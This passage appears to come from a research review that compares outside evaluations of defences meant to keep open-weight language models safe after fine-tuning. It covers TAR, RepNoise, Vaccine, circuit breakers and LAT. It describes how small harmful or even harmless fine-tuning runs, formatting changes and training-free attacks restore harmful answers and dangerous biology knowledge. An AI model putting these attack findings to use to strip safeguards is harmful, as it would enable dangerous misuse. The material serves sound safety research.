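Qi and colleagues used harmless data to test whether the two methods had removed knowledge or only hidden it. If a model has lost the knowledge needed for harmful answers, training on unrelated text should not bring it back. But training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Both examples that taught the model an obedient persona and ordinary instructions from Alpaca had this effect.

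Earlier researchers had chosen the Alpaca examples because they are unusually good at breaking safety training, so the result doesn't mean that a typical customer would break RepNoise by accident. It is still strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information, because 100 everyday instructions can't teach a model about violence or poisons.

Training a TAR-treated model on the ordinary biology texts that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the dangerous knowledge. This is slightly weaker evidence, because general biology could teach a model some of the answers.

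Qi and colleagues recovered some of the biology knowledge in the first public TAR model without any further training. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions, the same as guessing, when it had to pick an answer letter directly. It scored above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its answers in full. TAR's developers then released a second version, after removing many biology texts they had found in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

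The second version no longer leaked its knowledge in this way, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The preprint, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), lists further side effects. The table gives percentages, and lower is safer in the last two rows.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
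|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

A developer who checked only general knowledge would see a loss of about ten points and miss the collapse in mathematics. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Training a model to protect one kind of knowledge can evidently weaken its refusals, as a customer's harmless fine-tuning can.

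### Six defences over three passes of harmful data

Qi and colleagues varied the attacker's settings, whereas *A Few Steps Further*, by Itay Zloczower and colleagues, keeps them fixed and varies how long the attacker trains. It applies six defences to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Of these defences, only Vaccine perturbs hidden states. The others are Booster, VAA, SAM-unlearning, CTRAP and SDD, which the previous section placed in the four templates.

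The attacker trained a low-rank adapter for three passes (3,375 steps) over 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with no harmless data. Repeating this at three learning rates gave 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. The group tested each model at 21 points during training, measuring its StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts and its accuracy on 600 general questions.

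The harmfulness score rose in all 72 attacks on defended models, by an average of 0.372. This is not conclusive, because many of the defended models started close to zero, where the score can hardly fall, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. A comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three passes at the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1 models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

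The table gives four other results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

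The Vaccine result is particularly bad for the defence because the attack made the released model both more harmful and more capable. Vaccine trains on refusals, which may have made the immunised model less likely to answer questions, and the attack may have reversed this.

On Zephyr, CTRAP's self-destruction removed some of the model's general ability, but the model was still fairly capable and very harmful. VAA isn't designed for self-destruction, but it came closer to it on Qwen3. Accuracy there ended at about the level of guessing, so the model was probably of little use to anyone.

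VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, with harmfulness staying low at all three learning rates. But VAA had lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, a loss so large that few developers would release the model.

These experiments have several limits. The group ran each attack with only one seed and on the same dataset, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance. For four of the defences, including Vaccine and VAA, the group chose settings using the same general questions it used to measure general performance, which makes those defences look slightly less damaging to that performance than they are. It also adapted SAM-unlearning from a different task. The six defences did not include RepNoise or LAT.

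*Panacea* had reached a similar conclusion about Vaccine and RepNoise in 2025. Its developers called such defences fragile because a model could learn harmful behaviour in a few fine-tuning steps. They were proposing a rival defence, but the later results for Vaccine agree with theirs.

### Searching for the most effective attack

A real attacker can adjust the settings until the attack works, and Hossain and colleagues imitated this in TamperBench. For nearly every pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 training steps each. They then kept the most harmful result in which the model's loss of ability stayed within their limit. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores will somewhat overstate the harm, but this affects defended and undefended models alike.

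The 21 models tested included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each defended with a different method (LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers, TAR or CRL) and released by that method's developers. CRL (contrastive representation learning) extends circuit breakers by pulling the hidden states of harmful prompts together, so that the model can't tell the prompts apart well enough to give a detailed answer.

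The four hidden-state methods (LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers and CRL) gave almost no protection against malicious tampering. After the attacks, models defended with them refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. LAT, ReFAT and circuit breakers target jailbreaks, so their failure here is good evidence that resistance to jailbreaks does not carry over to fine-tuning.

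TAR did better, with a 38% refusal rate after the attacks, and its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model graded the answers by their content, TAR scored 24%, still far below the other defended models.

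T-Vaccine was one of seven defences that Hossain and colleagues trained themselves, using settings from the original papers where they could. They applied each defence to Llama-3-8B, with and without Meta's safety training, and to Qwen3-8B. On the two Llama models, T-Vaccine reduced the knowledge score from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with ten options per question. The average StrongREJECT score over the malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

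A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain this failure. When the researchers repeated the original T-Vaccine experiment, with Llama-2-7B and 10% harmful data, their version had a harmful score of about 7, lower than the 14.97 the developers reported. T-Vaccine therefore seems to work in the setting it was built for but fail against a stronger attack.

The score of 0.70 is somewhat lower than the 0.85 that an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged, but protection doesn't explain all of the difference. StrongREJECT measures how useful an answer is, so a model that has lost most of its general ability scores lower. Hossain and colleagues found the same effect in small models, which scored low because their answers were vaguer, not because they refused more often.

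Their limit on lost ability also means little for this model. The limit is relative to the defended model's score before the attack, which was already so low, at 8%, that it could hardly fall further.

Among the other defences they trained, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which retrains only the neurons involved in safety) averaged within 0.04 of the undefended models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

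### Removed knowledge under prompts and tampering

Che and colleagues tested whether eight unlearning methods could make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget dangerous biology, a broader comparison than the RMU and LAT results described earlier. They then tried five attacks through the prompt and six kinds of tampering. The fine-tuning attacks were very small, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly (guessing scores 25%) and a conversation score out of 10.

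| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

RepNoise and circuit breakers held up against prompts, losing only one or two points, but tampering recovered about 90% of what each had suppressed. A developer who tested these models only with prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

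TAR kept the score down, but the model could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason.

The comparison may be unfair to RepNoise. Che and colleagues trained each method on 1,600 dangerous texts, far fewer than RepNoise needed in its developers' own tests. RepNoise was also designed to stop a model from answering harmful questions, and biology papers are a different kind of data. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, co-wrote this comparison, so any unfairness was probably unintentional.

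In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and tampering worked on all nine. The eight included released models trained with LAT, circuit breakers and TAR.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested models throughout an attack instead of only at the end. They reasoned that a model staying safe for 400 steps is better protected than one that fails after 50, even if both end up the same. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. A model's score at each test was the share of dangerous biology questions it got wrong times the share of general questions it got right, and they averaged these scores over the attack. For example, a model that gets 40% of the biology questions wrong and 70% of the general ones right scores 0.28 on that test.

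Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.321 with LAT, 0.297 with circuit breakers and 0.145 with TAR (the paper's text gives 0.161). The undefended comparison model scored 0.316. The researchers conclude that LAT strikes the best balance of the three, but its lead over the undefended model is only 0.005. With 100 questions per test, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so this lead is too small to be meaningful. The undefended model was also Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3.

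A more basic problem with their score is that ignorance from any cause raises it. Phi-3-mini and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights took the top two places, though neither has a special defence. The LAT model was apparently one that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to resist jailbreaks. Nobody had tried to make it forget biology, so the test measured something LAT had not been used for.

The TAR figures are odd too. On average, that model got 91.7% of the dangerous questions wrong, while guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong. Its accuracy on general questions, 14.4%, was also below the level of guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, which would count as safety on the first test and as lost ability on the second.

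Attackers don't always need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that attacks that involve no training raised the success rate of harmful requests against the defences TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

The best result for lasting protection still comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data instead of training a finished model to resist tampering. But they were testing their own method, and none of the outside tests described here included the filtered models. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini did well for a similar reason, because Microsoft trained it largely on selected and synthetic text, but they did not test this explanation.

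The tests differ greatly in how much training they gave the attacker.

| Test | Main hidden-state methods | Main other methods | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | RepNoise | TAR | 10,000 examples once (RepNoise), 1,000 steps (TAR) |
| *A Few Steps Further* | Vaccine | VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP, SDD | 3,375 steps |
| Hossain and colleagues | T-Vaccine, ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL, LAT | TAR, Booster, SDD, RSN-Tune | 1,024 steps |
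| Che and colleagues | RepNoise, RMU, RMU with LAT, circuit breakers | TAR | 16 steps |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | LAT, circuit breakers | TAR | 500 steps |

When used to remove biology knowledge, RepNoise, circuit breakers and RMU with LAT failed within 16 steps, which is a much more serious problem than failing after 3,000. The attack on Vaccine lasted much longer, but in most of the defended runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness was already rising during the first pass through the data.

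### How the defenders can reply

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Rosati and colleagues allowed for this when they defined weak resistance, and Qi and colleagues also accept that these methods may make attacks harder for some attackers. They compare the methods to burglary-resistant safes, which can be certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know how much protection such a safe offers, even though they don't expect it to withstand every tool for ever. Developers of immunisation methods could similarly state which attack their method withstands and for how much training.

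The extra training needed to overcome the defences looks small. In most of the defended runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness rose over the same range of training data as in the undefended model. The paper also quotes advice from research on adversarial examples that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000, which applies well to fine-tuning because computing time is cheap.

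A developer could respond to longer attacks by training the defence for longer, but only until the model is released. After that, the attacker can see what the developer did and decide how long to train.

Tamirisa and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that TAR shows that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. The outside tests give them some support. TAR preserved more refusals than any other released defence that Hossain and colleagues attacked, and Che and colleagues recovered the least biology knowledge from it in their tests. VAA on Zephyr is a similar case. In each of these cases the model had lost much of its general ability, so it is still unclear whether the same resistance can be achieved with an acceptable loss of ability.

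Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster were built for a fine-tuning service, where the provider limits the attacker's training, so results from stronger attacks count less against them. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack of at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They first searched for the settings that made this attack most effective on each undefended model. They then tuned two defences against that attack, and finally searched again for the best attack on each defended model. Tuned Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

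The Qwen3-8B result is the best evidence from an outside test that immunisation can work when someone else controls the training. However, it comes from one model out of three, and neither of the two defences tested perturbs hidden states. The same test would be worth running on Vaccine and T-Vaccine, because their developers' own evidence comes from similar conditions.

This test used the version of TAR in the T-Vaccine developers' code, which simulates an attack of only one step, while the original simulates 64. *Targeted Vaccine* presumably used the same version when it reported that T-Vaccine did better than TAR. If so, that comparison is very weak evidence about the original TAR.

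The service setting also explains part of T-Vaccine's poor result on general knowledge. Hossain and colleagues point out that T-Vaccine's developers measured the model's usefulness after the customer's training, and may never have intended it to be useful before that training.

Many people who weaken a model's safety training do so by accident. Qi and colleagues say that protecting against this would count as progress even if a determined attacker could still defeat the protection. There is little evidence on how well such protection works. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35 and the CRL version with 0.26. That is a modest improvement, but CRL did not noticeably reduce general ability, and the people it would protect aren't trying to get around it.
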